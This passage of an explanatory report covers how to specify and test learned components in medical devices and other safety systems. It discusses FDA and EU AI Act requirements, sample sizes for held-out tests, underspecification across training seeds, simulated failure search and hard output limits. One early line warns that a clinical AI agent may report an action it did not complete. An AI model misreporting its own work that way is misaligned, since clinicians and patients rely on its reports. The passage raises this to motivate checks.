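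This method is less suitable on its own in a hospital, where a failure may injure someone. Most participants worked in consultancies or on companies' internal products, and Cannavale and colleagues expect their account to fit less well in safety-critical fields, where more of the specification has to exist in advance. A hospital can at least fix the agent's permissions before development starts: "The agent may read opticians' reports and propose entries for the patient's record. It cannot save an entry, book an appointment or send a message without a clinician's approval." Engineers can enforce these limits in the records system, whatever the model writes.

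Permissions do not ensure that the agent does its job. *InclusionMed* reports median failure rates on PhysicianBench of 17.4 percent for checkpoints on carrying out actions and 12.8 percent for those on clinical reasoning. Tests should therefore examine the patient's record after the agent has finished, since it may report an action it did not complete.

### When the supplier changes the model

A test result applies to one version of the model with one prompt and one set of settings. Wang and colleagues note that suppliers update commercial models continuously, so two studies can test different systems under the same name. In Zave and Jackson's terms, a hospital that relies on an old test result is making the domain assumption that the supplier has changed nothing. It can replace much of this assumption with a requirement in the contract:

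> The supplier identifies each version of the model and does not change a version after release. It gives 90 days' notice before withdrawing one. The hospital switches to a new version only after that version has passed the full evaluation suite with the prompt and settings that the hospital will use.

The full suite has to include requirements that the prompt leaves out, since Yang and colleagues found that those are the ones models most often stop meeting after an update. The ninety days also have to give clinicians enough time to extend the suite if the new version makes new kinds of mistakes. If no version passes in time, the glaucoma clinic can go back to retyping the pressures, provided it still has the staff.

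The supplier may withdraw the grader as well. The hospital should therefore store the old version's answers and regrade them with the new grader. Otherwise, if the score rises by seven points, the hospital cannot tell whether the answers have improved or the new grader is more lenient.

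## What do regulators and standards require to be written down?

A contract clause about model versions binds only the supplier and hospital that sign it, but a manufacturer must satisfy a regulator to sell a medical device that uses machine learning. Regulators have begun to list the documents they expect. These lists are fairly specific about which topics to cover but contain almost no numbers.

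### What the FDA recommends

The most detailed American text is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025. The FDA intends it to cover the documents in a marketing submission and the management of a device from design to maintenance. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance plans, which is for documents it will finish as resources allow, so manufacturers still appear to be working from the draft in December 2026. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that leaves something out can expect the reviewer to ask for it.

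The draft recommends that manufacturers describe the device's intended use, including who operates it, on which patients, in what setting, and how the output fits into their work. For the sepsis alert, the entry would specify that nurses use it on adult wards and that a page prompts a bedside check, not treatment. The draft also recommends describing where the training and test data came from, whom they represent, how experts set the reference standard, and how developers kept the two datasets separate. Manufacturers would report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for subgroups such as age, sex, race, clinical site and equipment. A monitoring plan would explain how they would detect a decline in performance after release and respond to it. Under the draft, this plan is one way of controlling risk and is not expected for every device.

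The appendices cover usability evaluation and include an example model card, a short standard summary of what a model is for and how well it performs. They also show the card in an example 510(k) summary, the public document for a device that the FDA clears because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Binding rules for particular device types also do not specify minimum performance values. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it created a category for retinal diagnostic software. Manufacturers in that category must measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values and give a confidence interval for each, but the rule sets no minimum for any of them. IDx-DR and AEYE-DS could therefore have different sensitivity goals.

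### One model update under a change control plan

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a significant change to a device, which could mean one every year for a model retrained annually. To avoid this, the manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) dates the first final guidance to 4 December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that the current guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

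A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The entries below are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Modifications | Retrain the model once a year on the last three years of admissions. The inputs, the output and the intended use stay the same |
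| Method | Test on recent records that the developers have not used. Release the new version only if the lower 95 percent confidence limit for sensitivity is at least 75 percent overall and 70 percent in each age group, and specificity is at least 90 percent |
| Impact assessment | Benefit: the model keeps up with new laboratory methods. Risk: it may miss patients whom the old version would have caught. Control: compare the two versions patient by patient before release |

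Suppose the FDA authorises the alert with this plan, and a year later the manufacturer retrains the model. The new version meets the limit on specificity and finds 332 of 400 sepsis cases in the test records, or 83 percent. The lower confidence limit is 79 percent, well above the overall minimum. Among patients over 80, it finds 46 of 60 cases, or 77 percent. Because this group has so few cases, the lower confidence limit is only about 65 percent, and the new version fails.

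The manufacturer now has to keep the old version in use, even if the new one is better overall. It could collect more records of patients over 80. If the new version found 184 of 240 cases, the rate would still be 77 percent, but the lower limit would rise to about 71 percent. The manufacturer could then release the update, record the results and revise the instructions, all without a new application. It could not lower the minimum for older patients to 65 percent after seeing the first result, because the FDA authorised the plan with a minimum of 70 percent. It also could not use the plan to extend the alert to children, because that would change the intended use.

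The FDA has authorised the test for later versions before those versions exist, and the manufacturer runs it itself. The numbers in the plan therefore matter more than those in an ordinary submission. If the plan had contained only the overall minimum, the manufacturer could have released the first retrained version without enough evidence about the oldest patients.

### The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

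The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a binding law that covers many sectors. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Four articles directly concern specification, and each contains a phrase that leaves the level to the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market.

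| Article | What the provider has to do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Thresholds are "appropriate to the intended purpose"; the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| 10, data governance | Document the data's origin, preparation and labelling, and look for biases and gaps | Data are "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible |
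| 14, human oversight | Let the people in charge understand the system's limits, resist over-reliance, override the output and stop the system | Measures are "commensurate with the risks" |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keep performance consistent, and state accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use | An "appropriate level" of each |

Article 9 does not allow providers to train the model first and then set the threshold at whatever it achieves, although that would be the most convenient method. Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. The developer of the care-management algorithm would have had to write down the assumption that spending represents the need for care, and a reviewer could then have questioned it.

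Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do. Doctors who can override every recommendation from a sepsis system might still follow some of the bad ones, as physicians did in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues. A hospital therefore needs a separate requirement on how often doctors catch the system's errors.

To compare ethnic groups, a provider needs data that European privacy law protects. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows providers to process such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A company that retrains its model every year may therefore have to collect the data again to repeat the comparison.

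### How the Act joins the medical device rules, and when

According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Section A of Annex I includes the EU's regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a third-party assessment.

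The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority designates to check products before sale. The manufacturer follows only the procedure for medical devices, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The manufacturer can add AI risks to its existing risk and quality management systems. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit a requirement of the AI Act where device law already gives equal or better protection.

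The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, none of the four articles applies yet.

| Date | What happens under the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 and 2 August 2027 | Deadlines for the Commission's guidelines on combining the two sets of rules, and for its decisions on which requirements to limit |
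| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under device law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to products under Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

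Unless it is intended for public authorities, a device already on the market before August 2028 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. The manufacturer can keep selling new units of the unchanged model. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then leave them unchanged, which is awkward for learned components because they may need retraining to stay accurate. The Act leaves room for something like an American change control plan, since it treats changes that the provider planned and the original assessment covered differently from unforeseen ones.

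One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. A manufacturer preparing for 2028 therefore has little official help in interpreting the word "appropriate".

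The arrangement for medical devices may not last until 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes to the device rules and to Annex I. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the proposal would move medical devices to Section B. The high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission wrote them into device law through further legal acts. The Omnibus made this move for machinery but left medical devices in Section A.

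Device manufacturers want the move. Their association, MedTech Europe, objected to parallel requirements under two laws and sees the revision as the next chance to remove them. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed a similar amendment during the Omnibus negotiations, arguing that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful obligations. The effect on patients would depend on what the Commission wrote into device law. If it copied the four articles, patients would lose little, but until it did, manufacturers would have no specific duty to test against thresholds set in advance or to document what their data represent.

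The timing of Parliament's vote is unclear. The Council of the European Union reported in the first half of 2026 that Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes a committee text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Omnibus only delayed the problem, because the demands on high-risk systems are still excessive.

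### Clinical safety standards in England

The English National Health Service has two standards for health software, whether or not it learns from data. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that put the software into use. The 2018 versions require each party to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a clinical safety case report.

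DCB0160 is the more unusual of the two standards because it requires the hospital to examine the hazards of its own use. American guidance and the four articles of the AI Act address mainly the manufacturer, who cannot know whether a particular ward has enough nurses to answer the alerts. The hospital's hazard log is also a natural place to check an AMLAS safety case's assumption that the component's requirements are right. Neither standard has any provisions specific to learned components, so a hospital could complete the log without asking how the model performs on its own patients.

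### What the technical standards add

ISO and IEC have published several documents specifically on learned components. ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, is the quality model for AI systems that Lewis and colleagues used as one of their starting points. It extends the general software quality model with properties such as robustness, transparency and an operator's ability to intervene. It also allows for the fact that a learned system will sometimes be wrong, so developers have to measure how often. The standard gives specification writers a vocabulary and a reason to include an error rate, but it does not set the rate. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, most of it from 2024, covers data quality in a similar way.

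ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards as they are. In Class II, existing standards do not fully apply, but additional methods can give enough assurance. In Class III, no such methods are known. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong in Class I, while a large neural network would not. The report also distinguishes between AI that makes safety decisions and AI that only influences them or that engineers use during development. Teams can use the classes to check, before they write any thresholds, whether known methods could show that the component meets them. As a technical report, it contains advice rather than requirements.

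For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas of two older standards to learned components. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is inadequate for the situation. A pedestrian detector that misses someone in an unusual coat belongs mainly to the second kind, since every part is working as built. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and then derive data requirements from the component's. They support the result with a safety argument and checks in use. The sequence resembles AMLAS, but a standard is easier to cite in a contract between a carmaker and its suppliers. ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify what share of pedestrians a detector may miss.

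### Should the texts contain numbers?

Legislators have good reasons to leave the number to the developer. A legal minimum for the share of correct alerts could allow the sepsis alert on one ward and forbid the same software on another where sepsis is rarer. A minimum sensitivity that suits a prompt to look at a patient may be far too low for an artificial pancreas. Legislators would have to set the rate, population, reference standard and conditions for thousands of kinds of device, and revise them as technology improved. Companies may also stop improving their devices once they reach the legal minimum.

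The objection to letting developers set their own thresholds is that they have an interest in choosing ones they can already meet. The developers of the SMIRK braking system disclosed the source of their 93 percent figure, but a company that borrowed a number in the same way and called it "appropriate" would be hard to contradict. Two notified bodies could also reach different conclusions about the same device, especially while most of the harmonised standards are missing. Patients have no part in choosing the threshold, but they are the ones who could be harmed if it is too low.

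The first argument is stronger against a single number in a general law than against numbers for a narrow type of device. The FDA could set a minimum sensitivity for retinal screening software, because the disease, the patients and the reference standard are much the same from one product to the next. Where devices differ too much for this, regulators could still require manufacturers to state which hazard the threshold controls, who judged the remaining errors acceptable, and why. Article 9 requires providers to set a threshold in advance and Article 15 requires them to declare the accuracy, but neither requires them to tell buyers why that level is enough.

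### How much the public can see

Letting developers choose the number is easier to defend if outsiders can compare their choices, but for devices on the American market they often cannot. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of the 130 summaries, 59 did not give the number of patients or cases in the evaluation, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

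In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed a larger set of summaries, covering 692 devices authorised up to 2023, and found similar gaps. Only 3.6 percent of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and about 82 percent did not report their ages. Without the ages, a buyer could not notice a fault like the use of children's X-rays as controls for the COVID-19 models.

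Both reviews cover only public information. The FDA may have seen subgroup results that the public summaries leave out, so the gaps in the summaries do not show that it authorised devices without seeing such results. The reviews also predate the 2025 draft guidance, which includes an example model card meant to make these summaries more informative. The card is only a recommendation, so a hospital that wants the subgroup figures should require them in the contract: "The supplier provides the number of cases, the sensitivity and the specificity for each patient group in the submission to the regulator, with confidence intervals."

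## What does passing a test on held-out data guarantee?

Most of the requirements in the earlier sections end in a test that compares the model's score on held-out data with a limit. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same source. If the sepsis alert passes, the hospital can expect a certain error rate, within a margin, among patients who resemble the test patients. The contract doesn't cover any particular patient, or a ward whose patients or routines differ from those in the test.

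### How many cases does a claim need?

Suppose the alert finds 90 percent of the sepsis cases in a test, and the hospital wants to claim a sensitivity of at least 85 percent. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the number of patients as

*N* = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (*SE*² × prevalence)

where *SE*, the standard error, is the acceptable margin divided by 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. A margin of 5 percentage points gives an *SE* of 0.0255, so the test needs about 140 true cases. If 5 percent of patients develop sepsis, the hospital has to include about 2,800 patients to find them. The same test would include about 2,660 patients without sepsis, enough to measure a specificity of 90 percent to within about one point.

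The figure of 140 is a little low because the formula assumes the margin is equal on both sides, which is inaccurate for percentages near 100. For the same precision, *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, specifies 158 cases. With the Wilson interval, a more accurate method, finding 126 of 140 cases gives a lower limit of 84 percent. Reaching 85 percent at the same detection rate takes about 200 cases.

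Even 200 cases leave a good model with a poor chance of passing. If the true sensitivity is exactly 90 percent, the observed figure will fall below 90 about half the time, and the alert will then fail. Wiesbrock gives a formula that takes this into account:

*n* = (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²

Here *p* is the share of cases that a good model misses, *p*₀ is the highest share the hospital will accept, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the risks of rejecting a good model and accepting a bad one. The last row of the table uses 10 percent for *p*, 15 percent for *p*₀, a 10 percent risk of rejecting a good model and a 2.5 percent risk of accepting a bad one.

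| What the hospital wants | True cases | Patients if 5% have sepsis | Patients if 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% observed, margin of 5 points by the simple formula | 140 | 2,800 | 7,000 |
| 90% observed, lower limit of 85% by the Wilson interval | 200 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| A 90% chance that a model with a true sensitivity of 90% passes | 470 | 9,400 | 23,500 |

Many published tests are much smaller, which can make their estimates of calibration unreliable. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They generated the outcomes so that the model was perfectly calibrated. Even so, among patients with a predicted risk below 5 percent, the estimated frequency of deterioration ranged from about 0 to 30 percent across the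 studies. A hospital that ran one study of this size could easily reject a good model or accept a bad one.

### Rare failures

Some hazards need a far lower limit than 15 percent. Suppose an artificial pancreas may give a dangerous dose in at most one decision in 10,000, and testers observe no dangerous doses at all. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives what they can conclude. If each decision fails with probability *π*, the chance of *n* independent decisions without a failure is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *π* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

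*π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how this "rule of three" is used for side effects that nobody observed in a drug trial. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 cases if they observe one failure.

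The test cases also have to be independent. An artificial pancreas that makes a decision every five minutes makes 30,000 in about 104 days, but consecutive decisions for one person are very similar, and a record without failures for that person is weak evidence about anyone else. Showing that the sepsis alert misses no more than 1 in 10,000 cases would take 30,000 patients with sepsis, which means 600,000 patients in total on a ward where 5 percent develop it.

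*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a report of zero events depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers overlook half of the dangerous doses, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Label errors also become a problem at these rates, since few clinical reference standards are wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

In Wiesbrock's example, a driverless train may miss at most one person in 100 million, and demonstrating this would take 300 million failure-free encounters with people on the track. Labelled data in such quantities are hard to obtain, so he suggests generating test cases by simulation. The resulting bound applies only to simulated people. To extend it to real people, engineers have to add a domain assumption that the detector fails no more often on real images than on simulated ones, and they need real images to check that assumption.

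### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

A large enough sample removes most of the uncertainty about the average, but it doesn't show how the model reaches its answers, and many different models can have the same average. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this underspecification with a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. The early data determine the growth rate but not *β* and *D* separately. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 days and *β* = 0.6 with *D* = 2.5 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 6 percent.

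A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so its training data leave much more undetermined. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model several times on the same data, usually changing only the seed. They confirmed that the models scored about equally on held-out data, then compared them on stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't.

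| Task | Models | Stress test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect diabetic retinopathy | 10, differing only in seed | 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data | Area under the curve varied more between models than on the 3,712 ordinary test images (*p* = 0.007) |
| Classify skin conditions | 10, differing only in seed | Test cases split by skin type | Accuracy varied more than expected by chance for one of four skin types (*p* = 0.03) |
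| Predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours | 15, from five seeds and three network types | Records with altered times of day and fewer blood tests | Gap between best and worst model grew from about 1.2 points to between 1.6 and 2.0 |
| Predict eye pressure from genes | 1,000 linear models, each using different gene variants | 14,898 people outside the mostly British training population | Rank among 9,662 British people barely predicted rank in the new group (correlation 0.135) |

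The retinopathy result is fairly convincing because the comparison accounted for the smaller number of images from the new camera. Two of the ten models had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic with that camera could have received either model, and the supplier's ordinary test would not have distinguished them.

The evidence on skin type is weaker. The models' accuracy seemed to vary for types II and IV, but a check showed that random noise could explain the variation for type II. With four skin types, there is about an 11 percent chance that at least one *p*-value will be 0.03 or lower even if all the variation is due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

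The kidney experiment is the most relevant to the sepsis alert. It used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from blood levels of creatinine. Staff take most routine samples at night or in the morning, so a sample at another time often means someone is already worried about the patient. A model can learn this pattern in the timing of tests instead of the physiology. To test for that, the researchers moved the records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that weren't relevant to the diagnosis.

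The changes in overall performance were small, and some of the gap between models came from the different network types. Individual decisions are more informative, especially those of two models that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers treated early-morning records as afternoon ones and removed the extra blood tests, the first model withdrew 1,400 warnings and the second withdrew 1,206, but only 423 were the same. The first model also issued 394 new warnings and the second 764, with 103 in common. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 330,000 early-morning creatinine samples, but a hospital that changed its laboratory hours would lose different warnings depending on a random seed that nobody had considered.

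Sometimes a model has to use a shortcut to fit the data as well as possible. In one skin-cancer dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots, so any model that made the best use of those images would rely on the ink, and retraining with another seed wouldn't help. In the kidney example, models could rely on the time of day but didn't have to. A model trained without the time stamp scored as well as the others on the ordinary test, which suggests that developers can sometimes add a requirement without losing accuracy. However, the researchers could still recover the time of day from that model's internal values with 85 percent accuracy, because other inputs also carried the information. Requiring that the model not receive the time of day is therefore weaker than requiring that its risk score not change when the time of day changes.

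### What later work confirmed and changed

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, formally defined underspecification and measured it by the share of possible models that fit the training and validation data well but disagree on data from elsewhere. They added a training penalty that forced models to rely on different features, rather than leaving random seeds to produce the differences. When answering questions about photographs, three of the models gave the same answers to most questions while using different parts of the image. They concluded that developers can't use the ordinary held-out test to choose the model that will work best elsewhere unless they add information, such as cases from the new setting or an expert's knowledge of which features matter.

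More precise estimates are now available of how much random seeds matter, and their effect on overall scores is often modest. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected results from medical imaging tasks such as detecting prostate cancer, and found standard deviations between seeds of 0.002 to 0.024 on scales from 0 to 1. They then simulated claims that one method beats another. If each method varies by 0.01 between seeds, a claimed advantage of 0.01 is quite likely to be false however many patients are in the test, because adding patients does not reduce the variation between training runs. Researchers would need an advantage of more than 0.03. The estimates came from test sets of 16 to 188 patients. The researchers expect less overall variation on larger test sets, though it may remain substantial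 within subgroups.

For a hospital, this result matters most when the supplier retrains the model. A large test of one finished model measures that model's performance directly, whatever random seed was used to train it. If the supplier retrains, even with the same code and data, the old test result is only an estimate of the new version's performance.

A model's scores can vary little between seeds even when the model fails badly. *Nanopath* (2026), which concerns models for images of tissue, reports standard deviations of about 0.002 and 0.0004 between three seeds for two versions of its training method. These are averages over a whole benchmark, in which differences on single tasks can cancel out. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested three training runs of one medical model. The runs scored between 0.726 and 0.744 on the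 main test of 507 cases, but only between 0.381 and 0.411 on 316 fresh cases from outside sources. A supplier who reports only the spread between seeds would miss this drop, so a specification should ask for both the spread and results on outside data: "The supplier trains the model with ten seeds and reports the lowest and highest sensitivity for each camera type and patient group, including at least one hospital that contributed no training data."

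### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for failures deliberately. A combination of circumstances that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only about a 26 percent chance of appearing in a random test of 3,000 cases, but a tester who suspects that it is dangerous can create it.

Bennaceur and colleagues ran the search on their simulated braking system using REAL, a framework they presented in June 2026. Engineers first describe the operating conditions as a grammar, a set of rules for combining actors, surroundings and behaviour into scenarios. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios, runs them in a simulator and favours those that come closest to violating a requirement. A failure counts as a counterexample if the scenario lies within the domain assumptions, D, and the system meets its specification, S, but the requirement, R, does not hold. Engineers then group similar failures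 to find the obstacle that caused them, such as a child taking up too little of the camera image.

The braking system used YOLOv5, a standard object detector. Bennaceur and colleagues tried repairs at four levels to address its failures with children and in fog.

| Level | Repair | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A larger version of the detector | Its accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
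| Data | Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Data | Brief retraining on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%; failures with children and in fog remained |
| System | Gentle braking from 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
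| Requirement | Explicit limits on visibility, response time and confidence | The guarantee covers fewer conditions and is easier to check |

The cautious-braking fallback is attractive because it required no retraining. But a car that starts to brake at 30 percent confidence will probably also brake more often for things that aren't pedestrians, and Bennaceur and colleagues don't report how often. The safety case for SMIRK treated unnecessary braking as a hazard too.

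Their explanation for the larger detector's failure is also doubtful. They attribute the late braking to longer processing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds per image, but a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Unless the delay accumulated over many images, something else probably caused the late braking, and an engineer who accepted the explanation might try to fix the wrong thing.

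The percentages are also less precise than they look. Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2 and 25 percent. The first fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the repeat had the same number, five successes would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. More importantly, none of these figures estimates how often the car would hit a child on a real road, because the researchers chose difficult scenarios rather than a random sample. Choosing difficult scenarios is a good way to find out how a system can fail.

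Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim their search is complete. Covering a dog running into the road or a pedestrian who falls, for example, would require new rules in the grammar. A repair can also cause a new failure, so repeating the process may never produce a system that meets all its requirements. The study involved no stakeholders and no comparison with another method, so it shows that the process can be carried out, but not that it finds more failures than an experienced tester would.

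Repairs that change the requirement deserve particular suspicion. If engineers remove fog from D, failures in fog no longer count as counterexamples, but the car can still encounter a child in fog. The change makes people safer only if something keeps the car from driving in fog or the driver knows when to take over. Likewise, a sepsis specification that excludes dialysis patients needs a rule for how nurses will recognise sepsis in them.

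A hospital can rarely simulate patients as realistically as a car company can simulate a street, but it can alter real records in ways that leave the right answer unchanged, as D'Amour and colleagues did by changing the time of day. Nurses and laboratory staff could suggest alterations, such as a delayed blood result, a temperature recorded in the wrong unit, or a missing patient history. Each alteration that changes an alert without a good medical reason is a counterexample, and the hospital can ask the supplier to fix the problem without first estimating how common it is.

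### Which claims can a test support?

A held-out test can support a claim about a rate, such as "this version of the alert finds at least 85 percent of sepsis cases among patients like those in the test". The test needs enough true cases, and if the claim is about patients over 80, it needs enough cases in that group. The supplier also must not have used the test to choose the version. Suppose a supplier trains ten versions that each have a true sensitivity of exactly 85 percent. Each has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing, but if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 22 percent. The supplier should therefore choose a version on other data and submit only that one.

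The original test supports a claim about another hospital, a new camera or next year's version only if we assume that nothing important differs. Stress tests can make this assumption more plausible, and testing on cases from the new setting can remove much of the need for it. After release, the hospital also has to check that the assumption remains true.

A test cannot prove that something never happens. For the AI Clinician, one recommendation to leave a patient with a mean arterial pressure below 55 untreated would refute the claim that no such patient goes untreated. A record of 30,000 correct recommendations would support only the claim that such failures occur less than about once in 10,000 recommendations. If the hospital needs a guarantee that they never occur, engineers have to prove the property for every permitted input or build the limit into the software around the model.

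## What can be proved or built in instead of tested?

A proof can cover every permitted input, including those no tester would think of, but it requires an exact statement of the property to be proved. For many learned components, nobody can write that statement in full, which is often why the team chose machine learning.

### Concepts that resist specification

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask how to specify pedestrian recognition. A definition built from legs, arms, a torso and a head leaves out a wheelchair user and anyone half hidden behind a van. "Leg" and "torso" are also no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". "Malignant lesion" is hard to specify for the same reasons. A dermatologist can list irregular borders and uneven colour, but some melanomas have neither, and "irregular" needs its own definition.

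ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for faults, assumes that engineers specify each component's safety requirements completely. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the methods it recommends, weighted them by strength of recommendation, and found that about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods don't apply without a specification. Training data cannot replace a specification because they contain a finite number of cases, while a specification covers every case of a given kind.

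Their first proposal is a rule about when to use machine learning. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, they must implement it in ordinary code. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" qualifies because radar and similar sensors can do it, but "detect pedestrians within 10 metres" does not. Sometimes the stronger obstacle requirement is enough, since a car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian. A hospital could apply the same rule to the sepsis alert and use ordinary code for "page the nurse when mean arterial pressure is below 55 in two consecutive readings".

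For the rest, Salay and Czarnecki want the strongest partial specification that engineers can write. A complete specification permits exactly one output for each input, whereas a partial one may permit several. It can consist of necessary conditions, such as that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. (They offer this as very likely rather than certain, and a few people have indeed been taller.) It can also contain invariants, which are changes *g* to the input *x* that must leave the output of the component *F* as it was:

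*F*(*g*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*)

Mirroring a photograph of a right eye makes it resemble a left eye, and it should not change the retinopathy grade. A model can meet all conditions like this and still misgrade the eye, but engineers can check each one on any photograph, labelled or not.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) propose specifying the whole system, or at least a part of it whose behaviour engineers can state exactly. They consider it unnecessary to specify the learned component formally. In their example, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from every object, a requirement that engineers can state without referring to pedestrians or neural networks.

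An artificial pancreas could have the requirement "never deliver more than 4 units of insulin in any two hours". Engineers can secure it by putting one line of ordinary code between the model and the pump:

delivered dose = the smaller of (recommended dose) and (4 − insulin delivered in the past two hours)

If the pump has delivered 3 units and the model recommends 2, the patient gets 1. The limit holds for any model, even an untrained one, provided the pump measures its deliveries correctly.

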